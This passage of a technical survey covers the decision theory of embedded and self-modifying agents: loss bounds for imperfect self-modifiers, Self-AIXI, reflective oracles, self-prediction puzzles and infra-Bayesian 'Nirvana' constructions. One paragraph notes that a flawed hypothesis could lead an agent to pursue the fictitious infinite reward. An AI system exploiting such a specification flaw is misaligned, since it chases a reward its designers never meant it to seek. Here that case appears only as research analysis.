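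This generality allows for environments that read an agent's code and discriminate against it. Orseau and Ring note that for every agent, some environment gives that agent no reward and every other agent the maximum, so no agent can match all the others in every environment, even in the long run. In their most extreme version, the environment also does the agent's computing. The agent is then a pattern of bits that the environment updates, and only whoever wrote the initial program makes a real choice. The theory can still rank initial programs, but it gives the agent itself little guidance.

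### Agents that optimise imperfectly

The theorem about realistic agents requires perfect optimisation. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) show that whether a nearly perfect agent does nearly as well depends on the kind of imperfection.

They use the same model of policy modification and study four kinds of defective agent. An *ε-optimiser* chooses actions whose value may fall short of the best by up to $\varepsilon$. The other three agents optimise perfectly, but what they optimise is flawed. A *misaligned* agent has a utility function that is off by up to $\varepsilon$ at each step. An *ignorant* agent, in a different sense from the one above, has beliefs that are off by up to $\varepsilon$ in the probability of any set of next observations. An *impatient* agent discounts the future by $\gamma$ when the correct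 factor is some larger $\gamma^*$.

For each defect, Tětek and colleagues give an upper bound on how much of the value still attainable at step $t$ the agent may lose from then on. They do not discount this loss back to the start. The last column gives the bounds for $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, where any agent could gain at most 10, except in the last row.

| Defect | Largest loss from step $t$ onwards | Example |
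|---|---|---|
| Imperfect choice of actions | $\min\left(\dfrac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\ \dfrac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$ | 0.01 at the first step, 0.68 at step 41, all 10 from step 67 |
| Wrong utility function | $\dfrac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$ | 0.2 |
| Wrong beliefs | $\dfrac{2}{1-\gamma}-\dfrac{2}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}$ | 1.65 |
| Too much discounting | about $\dfrac{2(\gamma^*)^k-1}{1-\gamma^*}$, where $\gamma^k=\tfrac12$ | about 87 out of 100, if $\gamma^*=0.99$ |

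Only the first bound grows with time. If the agent will lose $\delta$ at step $t$, discounting reduces that loss to $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ when valued from the start. An ε-optimiser can tolerate an expected loss of $\varepsilon$ at the start, so $\delta$ can be as large as $\varepsilon/\gamma^{t-1}$. This limit grows exponentially with $t$ because of the discounting, even if earlier errors don't cause later ones.

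Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that nearly reaches the bound. It has two actions, worth 1 and 0, and a chain of policies, each of which specifies the next. With the numbers in the table, the first 66 policies take the good action and all the rest take the bad one, so the agent gets nothing from step 67 on. Measured from the start, this endless run of zeros reduces the plan's value by less than 0.01, so the plan counts as nearly optimal.

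The bound holds on average rather than in every case, because the agent may adopt a successor that fails completely after one very unlikely observation. For perfect optimisers, Tětek and colleagues recover the earlier theorem by setting $\varepsilon=0$, but say it holds only with probability 1. This qualification could matter only after observations with probability zero, which the definitions in both papers rule out.

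Because they optimise perfectly, the agents with wrong beliefs or goals don't deteriorate. By the theorem about realistic agents, they never switch to a policy that is worse as judged by their own beliefs and goals, so their successors make the same mistakes but no larger ones. The factor of 2 in the second row arises because an agent can underrate the better option by $\varepsilon$ and overrate the worse one by $\varepsilon$. Wrong beliefs cause a larger loss than a wrong utility function in the example because small prediction errors accumulate. After $t$ steps, the chance that the predicted events have diverged from the real ones can reach $1-(1-\varepsilon)^t$.

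A loss that doesn't grow can still be enormous, as the last row shows. In the worst case, the impatient agent accepts a reward of 1 per step for a while and 0 forever after, when it could have had 0 for a while and 1 forever after. It values the two about equally if the switch comes when its discount weights have fallen to a half, which takes between six and seven steps with $\gamma=0.9$.

The deterioration does not require self-modification, since a single fixed policy that acts well for 66 steps and badly from then on would pass the same test at the start. The contrast Tětek and colleagues draw with unmodified agents assumes that an unmodified agent stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best after every history. This assumption is reasonable for an agent that recomputes its choice at each step with about the same accuracy. Self-modification removes this protection because the original procedure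 checks the later policies only once, when their failures are so far in the future that they look tiny.

Whether that matters depends on why the agent discounts. If its designers care less about the distant future, they lose at most $\varepsilon$ by their own standards. But designers often introduce discounting only to make planning manageable, in which case they care about step 67 as much as step 1. A discount factor closer to 1 slows the deterioration but raises the losses from wrong goals and beliefs, so an intermediate factor may give the best guarantee. Tětek and colleagues stress that these are worst cases, and leave open whether an agent that knew it was imperfect would be more reluctant to modify itself.

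### Judging a successor with limited means

To use the realistic formula, an agent must work out what its successor will do. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, consider agents that approve a self-modification only if they can find a proof that it is safe. Such an agent has to reason about a system at least as complicated as itself, which leads to self-referential arguments like those behind Gödel's incompleteness theorem. If its rules for trusting successors are too strong, they become inconsistent and the agent may approve obviously bad changes, but if they are too weak, it can't approve obviously good ones.

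A simpler obstacle is computing power. An agent that is thinking of buying a faster computer can't use its slow one to calculate what it would decide with the fast one, at least not before the offer expires. Hibbard (2015), in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, therefore gives up looking ahead beyond the next action. His agent instead goes back over its record and assigns each past step $i$ the value that in fact followed it,

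$$\mathrm{ov}_t(i)=\frac{\sum_{j=i}^{t}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,u(h_j)}{1-\gamma^{\,t-i+1}},$$

where $h_j$ is the history up to step $j$, and the denominator scales a short record up to the length of an endless one. The agent treats these figures as further observations, looks for the most probable program that explains them together with everything else it has seen, and uses that program to predict the value of each possible next action.

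This requires no assumption about what the agent will become. The drinker from before drank on twenty evenings. He did the good act on fifteen of them, which were worth 12 each, and the other five were worth 2 each, for an average of 9.5. He can therefore learn that drinking is worse than abstaining, even if his record contains only the actions he took and he doesn't know why some evenings went wrong. But he has to live through the bad evenings first, and he can judge a new kind of modification only by its resemblance to changes he has already seen. Hibbard accepts that safety claims about such an agent may have to rest on statistical confidence instead of proof.

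## Agents that learn to predict their own actions

Hibbard's agent learns the value of its options without predicting what it will do next. A more explicit approach is to have the agent predict its own actions the way it predicts everything else. It starts out uncertain about how it will behave, observes what it does, and revises its expectations. To value an action, it estimates what will probably follow, including its own later actions. This gives the realistic value with a learned policy in place of a known one, so nobody has to tell the agent which policy each action will lead to.

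### Self-AIXI

AIXI searches through all its possible futures afresh at every step. Game-playing programs such as MuZero need less search because they train a model to predict the moves their own search will pick, then use those predictions in later searches. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines an ideal agent, Self-AIXI, that relies on such predictions as far as possible.

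Self-AIXI keeps two mixtures. One is a mixture $\xi$ over environments, like AIXI's. The other is a mixture $\zeta$ over a set $\mathcal{P}$ of policies that the agent might be following:

$$\zeta(a\mid h)=\sum_{\pi\in\mathcal P}\omega(\pi\mid h)\,\pi(a\mid h),\qquad \omega(\pi\mid hao)=\omega(\pi\mid h)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid h)}{\zeta(a\mid h)} .$$

Here $\omega$ is the weight of each policy. A policy gains weight when it gave the agent's latest action a higher probability than the mixture as a whole did. Observations change only the weights of the environments, and actions change only the weights of the policies. The agent then chooses

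$$\pi_S(h)\in\arg\max_a\, Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a),$$

where $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$ is the value of taking $a$ now and acting as $\zeta$ predicts from then on. AIXI's formula has a maximum at every future step, but this one has a single maximum, over the action that the agent is about to take.

Suppose the drinker reasons this way, giving 90% of the weight to a policy that always does the good act after a drink and 10% to one that does it three times in four, which corresponds to $q=0.5$. He expects to do the good act with probability 0.975, so the drink is worth $2+9.75=11.75$ and he takes it. The first time he does the bad act, the first policy loses all its weight because it assigned that action zero probability. He now expects to do the good act with probability 0.75, values the drink at 9.5 and abstains. He learns this from his executed actions alone, which the drinker who planned by AIXI's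 formula could not do.

The improvements from each single maximisation accumulate. The agent picks an action that it estimates is at least as good as the average action under $\zeta$. That action enters the history, $\zeta$ adjusts to an agent that makes such improvements, and the next estimate reflects them. Catt and colleagues also tested practical approximations of Self-AIXI and AIXI in five environments. The Self-AIXI approximation did better in three and equally well in the other two.

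### What the convergence theorem needs

The main theorem about Self-AIXI is that it ends up planning as well as AIXI. For every environment in the class,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,V^{*}_{\xi}(h)-V^{\pi_S}_{\xi}(h)\,\big]\to 0$$

as the history $h$ gets longer, where $V^{*}_{\xi}$ is the best attainable value under the mixture $\xi$ and the expectation runs over the histories that Self-AIXI itself produces. The yardstick is the agent's beliefs about the world, which may still be wrong. With a further condition on how well those beliefs predict what AIXI would have experienced, the two agents also come to do equally well in the true environment.

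The proof relies on $\zeta$ learning to predict the agent. Once it does, the agent's best single action is hardly better than expected under $\zeta$, so no one-step change would help much. The proof also needs two assumptions to show that a policy that no one-step change can improve is close to the best policy overall.

One is that the set $\mathcal{P}$ contains Self-AIXI's own policy, since a mixture can't be relied on to learn a policy it doesn't contain. The other is a condition that Catt and colleagues call being sensible off-policy. As the proof uses it, the condition concerns the shortfall $\Delta(h)=V^{*}_{\xi}(h)-V^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h)$, the amount by which the agent's predicted conduct falls short of the best possible. On average, the shortfall after the worst next action may be at most $1+\alpha$ times the shortfall after the action that the agent really takes, with $1+\alpha<1/\gamma$.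 If $\gamma=0.9$, it may be at most about 11% larger. When the condition holds and one-step changes would gain less than $\beta$, the whole shortfall is less than

$$\frac{\beta}{1-\gamma(1+\alpha)} .$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\alpha=0.05$, a one-step gain of 0.01 allows a total shortfall of 0.18.

Catt and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that Self-AIXI meets this condition except in some exotic classes of environments. Wyeth says that the condition is inscrutable and essentially assumes the conclusion.

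### Fitting the agent into its own hypotheses

The assumption that $\mathcal{P}$ contains the agent's policy is also harder to satisfy than it looks, because Self-AIXI's policy depends on $\zeta$. Adding that policy to $\mathcal{P}$ changes $\zeta$, and the agent may then follow a different policy that is not in the enlarged set.

Joint AIXI, which Wyeth and Hutter analyse, is one attempt to avoid a separate set of policies. It predicts the whole interleaved sequence of actions and observations with a universal mixture of all programs that generate such sequences, then plans all the way ahead as AIXI does. Because each program predicts actions as well as observations, the agent's own actions shift the programs' weights. If $\nu_i$ is the distribution that program $i$ generates and $w_i$ is the program's initial weight, the program's weight after history $h$ and action $a$ is proportional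 to $w_i\,\nu_i(ha)$.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that this mixture can fail to learn a trivial environment. The agent's action is 0 or 1, and the environment returns the same digit as the reward. For some sequences of actions, the joint mixture's probability that every reward matches its action approaches zero as the run gets longer. AIXI's mixture can't fail in this way, because it gives the copying environment a fixed positive weight. That environment predicts every reward perfectly, whatever the actions, so the probability of the whole run never falls below that weight. In the joint mixture, a program can lose weight by mispredicting the actions, even if it predicts every reward correctly.

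The failure is a worst case, and the agent might never take the actions that cause it. The sequence of actions has to be uncomputable, and Wyeth and Hutter choose it adversarially because they could find no useful guarantee about what joint AIXI would do. The result also depends on the technicality that some programs in the mixture stop producing output, so the probabilities of the possible next digits add up to less than 1. If we rescale them to add up to 1, the mixture learns to predict any deterministic environment, whatever the agent does. Whether anything similar holds for environments that involve chance is an open problem, and Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely.

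Reflective oracles remove the underlying difficulty. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer, such as whether a given program will ever stop. An ordinary oracle handles only programs that don't consult it, because a program that did could ask the oracle to predict its own next action and then do the opposite.

A reflective oracle can answer questions about programs that consult it. Each question has the form "Does this program output 1 with a probability greater than $p$?" The oracle must answer correctly if the true probability is above or below $p$, but it may answer at random if the probability is exactly $p$. For example, a program might query the oracle about whether the program itself outputs 1 with a probability greater than one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. The oracle can answer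 yes half the time. The program then outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, so the oracle is allowed to randomise and there is no contradiction.

Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced these oracles in 2015. An agent that plans using an oracle is itself a program that consults the oracle, so a mixture over all such programs includes the agent. No ordinary computer can run these oracles, but a program can approximate at least one of them with guesses that eventually settle on the right answers. No one has shown this for exact AIXI.

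Wyeth combines these pieces into an agent called self-reflective AIXI. It predicts actions and observations with a single mixture over programs that consult a reflective oracle, and it plans one step ahead:

$$\pi_S(h)\in\arg\max_a\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Big[\sum_{i\ge t}\gamma_i r_i\;\Big|\;h,a\Big].$$

Here $\xi$ is the joint mixture, $r_i$ the reward at step $i$ and $\gamma_i$ its discount weight. Wyeth also shows that, with reflective oracles, the joint mixture and Self-AIXI's pair of separate mixtures assign the same probabilities up to a constant factor. An agent can therefore learn whether its actions and its surroundings are connected, whether it starts with a joint mixture or separate ones.

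### Corrupted actions

An agent that predicts its own actions needs no special patch to deal with corrupted ones. Let $f$ be the corruption, so that $f\circ\pi_S$ is the policy actually followed. If the reflective-oracle programs can compute both the environment $\mu$ and the corruption, then the mixture includes their combination, and the agent learns to predict what it really does. If the corruption also leaves every action at least some fixed chance of happening, then

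$$Q_{\xi}(h,a)-Q^{\,f\circ\pi_S}_{\mu}(h,a)\to 0 .$$

The agent comes to value each action by what will happen afterward under its corrupted policy. The cleaning robot, for example, would expect to misbehave again in the radioactive rooms and take the resulting damage into account before going in.

The agent still assumes that it controls its current action. Wyeth argues that this is harmless in two simple cases. If the agent has lost control entirely, its selection makes no difference, so no selection is a mistake. If there is only a small, uniform chance of slipping to another action, the action it would most like to perform is also the best one to attempt. The assumption causes errors if something systematically swaps two actions. Hardened AIXI would learn to intend one in order to get the other, but self-reflective AIXI keeps selecting the action it wants done.

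### Sink or swim

An agent that predicts its own actions can miss a better outcome if it underestimates itself. Wyeth illustrates this with an example he credits to Diffractor, the online name of Alexander Appel. An agent on an island wants to reach another island. It swims very well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose that staying is worth 5, swimming across 10 and drowning 0. If the agent assigns probability $p$ to swimming once it has jumped, then jumping has an expected value of $10p$, and the agent jumps only if $p$ is above 0.5.

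Suppose $p$ is 0.4. The agent stays on the shore. If it were in the water, it would certainly swim, because it would compare 10 with 0 and choose 10. Its doubt that it would swim is mistaken, but staying on the shore gives it no evidence of this. One hypothesis is that the agent always takes the action it estimates to be best. Another is that it does so on land but sinks in water. Both predict that it will stay, so each day of staying leaves their relative weights unchanged.

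The condition of being sensible off-policy can also fail this way. After staying, no policy does better than the one the agent predicts it will follow, so the shortfall is zero. After jumping, the best policy gets 10 and the predicted one gets 4, a shortfall of 6. The condition fails because no percentage of zero equals 6. To meet it, the agent would in effect have to know that it would swim, without ever having been in the water.

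Random slips would help here, because an agent that sometimes fell in by accident would swim and learn that it can. This is why the guarantee for corrupted actions requires every action to always have some chance of happening. Such slips are less desirable where an action does irreparable harm.

AIXI has a similar problem with the outside world. If it starts out convinced that some harmless action is disastrous, it may never test the belief. Wyeth finds the problem more jarring when the belief is about the agent's own actions, because the agent could have been designed to trust itself. An agent that planned the whole crossing in advance would go. But with the same trust, the robot would go back into the radioactive rooms, and Wyeth suspects that the trade-off is inherent.

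Wyeth tried to show that moderate self-trust is enough for a near-optimal policy. If an agent knows its environment, makes the best choice at each step, and correctly expects to do the same after every possible history, then its policy is optimal. His theorem was meant to extend this result to agents that are only nearly sure of their environment and their future choices. According to the theorem, an agent in a deterministic environment comes as close as we like to the best policy if it gives enough weight to the hypothesis that combines the true environment with its own rule for choosing at each step.

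Wyeth has since marked the theorem as broken. The proof replaces the agent's estimates for later steps with the values of the best actions, but the estimates can be too low for actions that the agent doesn't expect to take. In a variant of sink or swim, the agent gives 99% of the weight to an accurate hypothesis, which describes the water correctly and predicts that the agent will stay on the shore. The other 1% goes to a pessimistic hypothesis, in which the agent jumps half the time and then drowns nine times in ten. To value jumping, the agent has to condition on having jumped. The accurate hypothesis gives jumping zero probability, so all the weight moves to the pessimistic one, and the agent values jumping at 1. It therefore stays, as the accurate hypothesis predicted, and gets 5 when it could have had 10. The result would be the same if the pessimistic hypothesis had started with a weight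 of one in a million.

If the agent had instead been 99% sure that it would jump and swim, it would have valued jumping at nearly 10 and jumped. Either belief confirms itself, and the theorem's condition doesn't distinguish between them. Wyeth suggests that a specially chosen "cooperative" reflective oracle might allow a repair, but he doubts that the theorem is true as stated. His post still carried this correction in May 2026.

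### Universes that include the agent

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops the joint approach into a general theory, mainly for worlds with several learning agents. Its hypotheses are "universes", each describing the agent's policy and its environment together. The agent keeps a mixture $\rho$ over universes and updates it on both its actions and its observations.

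What this adds to Self-AIXI is that the agent's beliefs about itself and about the world can depend on each other. Meulemans and colleagues measure the dependence in a universe with policy $\pi$ and environment $\nu$ by

$$\log\frac{w(\nu,\pi)}{w(\nu)\,w(\pi)},$$

where $w$ is the agent's prior weight. The measure is zero if the agent treats the two as independent. It is positive if the agent thinks they go together, for example because the environment contains a copy of the agent.

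The standard illustration is a prisoner's dilemma against a copy. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent that is 90% sure that its opponent will act as it does values cooperating at $0.9\cdot 2=1.8$ and defecting at $0.9\cdot 1+0.1\cdot 3=1.2$, so it cooperates. It would cooperate at any confidence above 75%. Self-AIXI can't reason like this within a single round, because its action doesn't change its beliefs about the opponent.

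That is consistent with Wyeth's finding that joint and separate mixtures differ only by a constant factor, because such a factor becomes negligible only after a lot of data. In a single round against a copy, the agent's choice depends entirely on its prior.

By the central theorem about prediction, if $\rho$ gives positive weight to the true universe, then its predictions of the entire future, including the agent's own actions, converge to the true probabilities with probability 1, even if other agents are still learning. Meulemans and colleagues use this theorem to study games that players repeat indefinitely while seeing all of each other's moves. They show that agents that plan fully ahead with such mixtures eventually reach an approximate "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent acts optimally by its own beliefs and those beliefs predict the players' actual behavior almost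 exactly. To ensure that the mixture includes the true universe, they use either reflective oracles or a new construction of theirs, the reflective universal inductor.

These guarantees concern what actually happens. The agent that stays on its island for fear of drowning satisfies the prediction theorem, since it predicts that it will stay and it does. The theory also sets no limit on computing power.

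Meulemans and colleagues consider agents that plan $k$ steps ahead and then rely on self-prediction:

$$Q^{k}_{\rho}(h,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\rho}\Big[(1-\gamma)\,r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^{k-1}_{\rho}(hao,a')\;\Big|\;h,a\Big],$$

where $Q^{1}_{\rho}$ is the one-step value. They expect such an agent to extend its own foresight. Once its self-model has learned to imitate $k$-step planning, planning $k$ steps on top of that amounts to planning $2k$ steps, and so on. Under further assumptions, it converges to an agent that plans without limit.

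Planning with a larger $k$ removes an agent's justified doubts about its next few actions as well as its unjustified ones, so it doesn't settle how far the agent should trust itself. On the island, a two-step planner jumps because it selects the swimming itself instead of predicting it. But if the crossing required a new decision at every stroke, the planner might again stay ashore, and it would then never get the experience that is supposed to improve its foresight. A two-step planner also takes the drink, which it values at 12 because it selects the good act that should follow.

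### One step or a whole plan

Agents that treat their own actions as evidence can also differ in how much of a plan they consider at once. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, distinguish two kinds of agent that plan a whole sequence, choosing their later actions as part of the plan. An action-evidential agent predicts each observation from the actions up to that point. A policy-evidential agent conditions from the start on carrying out the entire plan, including what it would do in situations that may never arise. Wyeth's one-step agent instead conditions on its next action and predicts its later ones.

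The table applies all three methods to the drink with $q=0.5$ and to the swim with $p=0.4$. The agent's record contains executed actions, and the agent knows what each action yields.

| How the agent treats its later actions | Drinking (abstaining is worth 10) | Jumping (staying is worth 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts them | 9.5, so it abstains | 4, so it stays |
| Plans them, using each as evidence in turn | 12, so it drinks | 10, so it jumps |
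| Conditions on the whole plan at once | 12, so it drinks | 10, so it jumps |

Conditioning on a plan means asking what would happen if the agent carried it out, not how likely the agent is to do so. Each approach therefore gets one of the two cases wrong. The one-step agent stays ashore because of a false belief and would jump if it had a more accurate one, but agents that plan the whole sequence drink no matter how much evidence they have of their own lapses.

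The two ways of using a plan as evidence come apart when a hidden fact affects both the agent's actions and its prospects. Everitt, Leike and Hutter imagine a parasite that makes people fond of cats and later makes them ill. Petting a kitten is pleasant and harmless, but it is evidence of infection. Evidential decision theory uses an action as evidence about such hidden facts, and so advises against petting. Causal decision theory counts only what the action brings about, and so recommends it. If $s$ is the hidden fact, the two theories predict the next observation $o$ by

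$$\text{evidential: }\sum_s \mu(s\mid h,a)\,\mu(o\mid s,h,a),\qquad \text{causal: }\sum_s \mu(s\mid h)\,\mu(o\mid s,h,a).$$

Now suppose that the agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and that it may meet a kitten later. The policy-evidential agent notes at the outset that it wouldn't pet a kitten, takes this as a sign of good health, and skips the doctor. Although its method is more thorough, it relies on a choice that it hasn't made and may never face. The action-evidential agent draws no conclusion until it meets a kitten, so it sees the doctor. Under causal decision theory the distinction between the two agents disappears, because intervening on a later action provides no evidence about earlier events.

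Everitt, Leike and Hutter argue that an agent usually can't abuse this method to make an unwanted event look unlikely. For example, an agent that dislikes rain might try to make rain look unlikely by planning to do something wildly out of character if it rained. But the agent must choose a plan it would still follow when the time comes, and once it was raining, the wild action would usually no longer be the best one.

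They also apply the theories to agents that can influence their own later choices. In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it expects the agent not to take a second box containing $1,000. Evidential agents take only the closed box, and causal agents take both. Suppose the agent can first pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. An evidential agent doesn't need the contract. A causal agent signs if the predictor hasn't made its prediction yet, because the fine will change the agent's later choice and the predictor will foresee this. It ends up with $700,000 instead of $1,000. If the agent can instead look inside the closed box before choosing, evidential agents refuse to look, because they know they would then take both boxes.

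Conditioning on a whole policy, as Everitt, Leike and Hutter define it, does not help a guest predict how a host who reads policies will respond to his. Under their definition, conditioning on a policy rules out the histories in which the agent acts against it. Suppose the host pours a weak drink for a guest who would refuse a second glass, but never offers a second glass. The guest then neither accepts nor refuses one in any possible history, so conditioning on either policy rules nothing out, and he expects the same drink in both cases. To represent the difference, his hypotheses would have to let the host respond to the policy itself.

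## Putting the agent's policy inside its hypotheses

The guest could work out which drink he will get if his hypotheses described how the host responds to each policy. His hypotheses can't include an exact model of the host, because the host's behavior depends on what the guest would do, so the model would have to contain an exact model of the guest. As Kosoy points out on the podcast AXRP (2021), an agent is too big to fit into its own hypotheses, which was already a problem for AIXI.

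Reflective oracles avoid this problem with an imaginary device. Kosoy and Appel instead allow hypotheses to be incomplete. A hypothesis about a stream of digits might specify only that every second digit is 0. Many probability distributions fit that description, and the hypothesis is the credal set containing all of them. An agent that can't describe the world exactly may still have a true partial description of it.

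### Belief functions

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a belief function $\Theta$. For each policy $\pi$, it gives a set $\Theta(\pi)$ of pairs $(\lambda\mu, b)$, where $\mu$ is a probability distribution over histories, $\lambda$ is a weight and $b$ is a constant. If $u$ is the agent's utility, a pair is worth $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[u]+b$. The agent values a policy at the lowest worth in its set and chooses the policy for which this figure is highest:

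$$\underline{\mathbb{E}}_{\Theta(\pi)}[u]=\min_{(\lambda\mu,\,b)\in\Theta(\pi)}\big(\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[u]+b\big),\qquad \pi^*\in\arg\max_\pi\ \underline{\mathbb{E}}_{\Theta(\pi)}[u].$$

Before it observes anything, an agent can set every weight to 1 and every constant to 0, which leaves an ordinary credal set for each policy. After an observation, the weights and constants keep the agent's choices consistent with its original plan. They also make hypotheses more flexible. A plain set of distributions is a property that the true distribution either has or lacks, and the agent gets a guaranteed minimum if the distribution has it. Kosoy compares a hypothesis with weights and constants to a fuzzy property, for which the guaranteed minimum varies with the true distribution.

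For the host who reads policies, the belief function gives each drinking policy a set containing one distribution, with $q=0.2$ if the policy is to refuse a second glass and $q=0.9$ if it is to accept. Abstaining is then worth 10, drinking with a policy of refusing is worth 11, and drinking with a policy of accepting is worth 7.5, so the guest drinks and resolves to refuse.

This gives the right answer, but it assumes that the guest already has a table of what happens under every policy. Most learning theory concerns environments, which respond to actions. Kosoy and Appel therefore looked for a way to represent the host's dependence on the guest's policy with a set of ordinary environments.

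### One environment for each policy

The construction starts with a policy-dependent environment $\mu(o\mid h,a,\pi)$. For each deterministic policy $\pi'$ that the agent might have, we fix the last argument to get an environment $\mu(o\mid h,a,\pi')$, which behaves as if the agent's policy were $\pi'$, whatever the agent's actual policy is. We then modify each environment so that if the agent ever acts against $\pi'$, the history ends in Nirvana, a fictitious outcome with infinite reward. The agent has Knightian uncertainty about which of these environments it is in.

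To apply this to the party, we need to change the host's behavior slightly. Suppose he now offers a second glass to one drinker in ten, chosen at random, and the second glass itself makes no difference to anyone. (Kosoy and Appel do not report the figures in this example and its variations, which are new applications of the construction.) The rows below are the guest's real policies, and the columns are the policies written into the environments.

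| The guest's real policy | Environment for "abstain" | Environment for "drink, refuse" | Environment for "drink, accept" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 10 | Nirvana | Nirvana |
| Drink, refuse | Nirvana | 11 | 7.5, with a 10% chance of Nirvana |
| Drink, accept | Nirvana | 11, with a 10% chance of Nirvana | 7.5 |

Any chance of an infinite reward makes the expected value infinite, so the minimum in each row is the one entry without Nirvana. That entry always comes from the environment whose written-in policy is the guest's own. The three minima are 10, 11 and 7.5, the same values that the belief function gave directly. By choosing a policy, the guest in effect chooses which environment is the worst case, although no environment in the set depends on his actual policy.

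The agent never expects to reach Nirvana. Nirvana's only function is to keep mistaken predictions out of the minimum. Appel at first regarded it as an odd trick that happened to work, but now thinks it follows from the mathematics. Suppose one starts with a hypothesis about the whole world, including the agent, and asks what it implies for an agent with a given policy. According to Appel, the most obvious way to do this produces Nirvana automatically.

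The construction also led Kosoy to claim that, in general, counterfactuals (statements about what would happen if the agent acted differently) are meaningful only if the agent has Knightian uncertainty about its own behavior. If the guest were certain that his policy was to drink and refuse, he would have only the middle column of the table. Both other policies lead to infinite expected reward in that column, so the comparison would be useless. He needs a column for each policy he might choose, and he must not assign probabilities to the columns.

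This argument depends on attaching Nirvana to wrong predictions. Self-AIXI assigns ordinary probabilities to its own actions and still compares those actions by conditioning on each one. But such an agent can stay on its island because it expects to stay. An agent with no probabilities for its own choices can't decide against swimming for that reason.

### How large the reward has to be

Kosoy and Appel consider two versions of Nirvana. It can be an infinite reward, or the highest ordinary reward at every step from then on (a reward of 1 forever, if rewards are between 0 and 1). The second version makes the mathematics simpler and fits better with learning theory, but it doesn't always eliminate wrong predictions.

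A drinker at the party can get at most 12. Suppose Nirvana is worth 12 and the party happens once. A guest who would refuse, but whose environment treats him as an accepter, expects $0.9\cdot 7.5+0.1\cdot 12=7.95$. That is less than the 11 he gets when the environment predicts him correctly, so the minimum now comes from the environment that mispredicts him. He therefore values drinking at 7.95 and abstains. Nirvana would have to be worth at least 42.5 to restore the right answer.

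Repetition can make up for the smaller reward. Suppose the party takes place every evening, with a discount factor $\gamma$ from one evening to the next and a chance $\varepsilon$ of a second glass each time. A wrongly predicted refuser gets 7.5 an evening until the first offer exposes the mistake, and 12 from then on. His discounted average per evening is

$$\frac{(1-\gamma)(1-\varepsilon)\cdot 7.5+12\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)} .$$

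With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.9$ this is 9.9, and the guest still abstains. With $\gamma=0.99$ it rises to 11.6, above 11, so the minimum moves to the correct environment and he drinks. If the host offers a second glass only once in a thousand evenings, it falls to 7.9. The weaker Nirvana therefore fails when the situation that would expose a wrong prediction is very unlikely, or so far in the future that discounting makes it negligible.

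Infinite reward creates a problem if the agent can randomize its actions. An agent that tosses a coin to choose an action has some probability of deviating from any deterministic policy, so it would expect an infinite reward in every environment. Kosoy and Appel therefore allow only deterministic policies and treat the coin as part of the environment. The agent decides whether to toss it, and its hypotheses can include coins that are biased or that a predictor can see.

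A more serious worry is that an agent might pursue the infinite reward. If we deleted the last column of the table, every remaining entry in the last row would contain some chance of Nirvana. The guest would then become an accepter, expecting an infinite reward but getting 7.5. Appel excludes such hypotheses by requiring that every policy have at least one possibility without Nirvana. This works if the hypothesis is built correctly, but if the designer forgot to include such a possibility for one policy, the agent would prefer that policy.

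### When nothing can expose a wrong prediction

The original host never offers a second glass ($\varepsilon=0$), so a refuser whom the environment treats as an accepter gets a strong drink and has no chance to show that the prediction was wrong. He never deviates from the policy written into the hypothesis, so he never reaches Nirvana, however much it is worth. Under this construction, drinking is worth 7.5 for both kinds of guest, and both abstain.

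Conditioning on a whole policy also failed with this host, because neither method has any effect unless some possible history deviates from the policy.

Kosoy and Appel distinguish three classes of hypothesis, and the two hosts belong to different classes. A *causal* hypothesis comes from a set of environments that respond only to actions, possibly with Nirvana among the outcomes. A *pseudocausal* hypothesis contains no Nirvana and satisfies one extra condition. If a possibility in $\Theta(\pi)$ gives positive probability only to histories that could also occur under another policy $\pi'$, then $\Theta(\pi')$ must contain that possibility too. An *acausal* hypothesis also contains no Nirvana but needn't satisfy this condition.

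The hypothesis is pseudocausal if the host sometimes offers a second glass, because in one case out of ten the strong drink comes with an accepted second glass, which can't happen to a refuser. If the host never makes the offer, everything that happens to an accepter could also happen to a refuser. The condition would then require the refuser's set to include the strong drink, which it doesn't, so the hypothesis is acausal.

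Appel proves that adding Nirvana turns any pseudocausal hypothesis into a causal one, and that removing it recovers the original. For acausal hypotheses, this works only if the agent also marks some zero-probability outcomes as possible and treats them as an infinitesimal chance of infinite reward, which keeps them out of the minimum. An agent can instead use the belief function directly, without environments. Either method gives the refuser 11.

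Most well-known puzzles about predictors are pseudocausal. In Newcomb's problem, the agent always gets to choose, so any wrong prediction can be exposed. In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a coin and asks the agent for $10 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. The coin lands tails half the time, so a wrong prediction has an even chance of being exposed.

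The transparent version of Newcomb's problem differs in that the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor fills the large box only if it expects the agent to leave the small one when it sees the large one full. A perfect predictor makes this problem acausal, because an agent it misjudged would see an empty large box and could never prove the predictor wrong. Any fixed chance of error makes the problem pseudocausal again. According to Appel, perfect prediction causes trouble only when the agent must accept a loss in a good situation for that situation to arise at all. Refusing a pleasant second glass to get a weaker first one is such a case.

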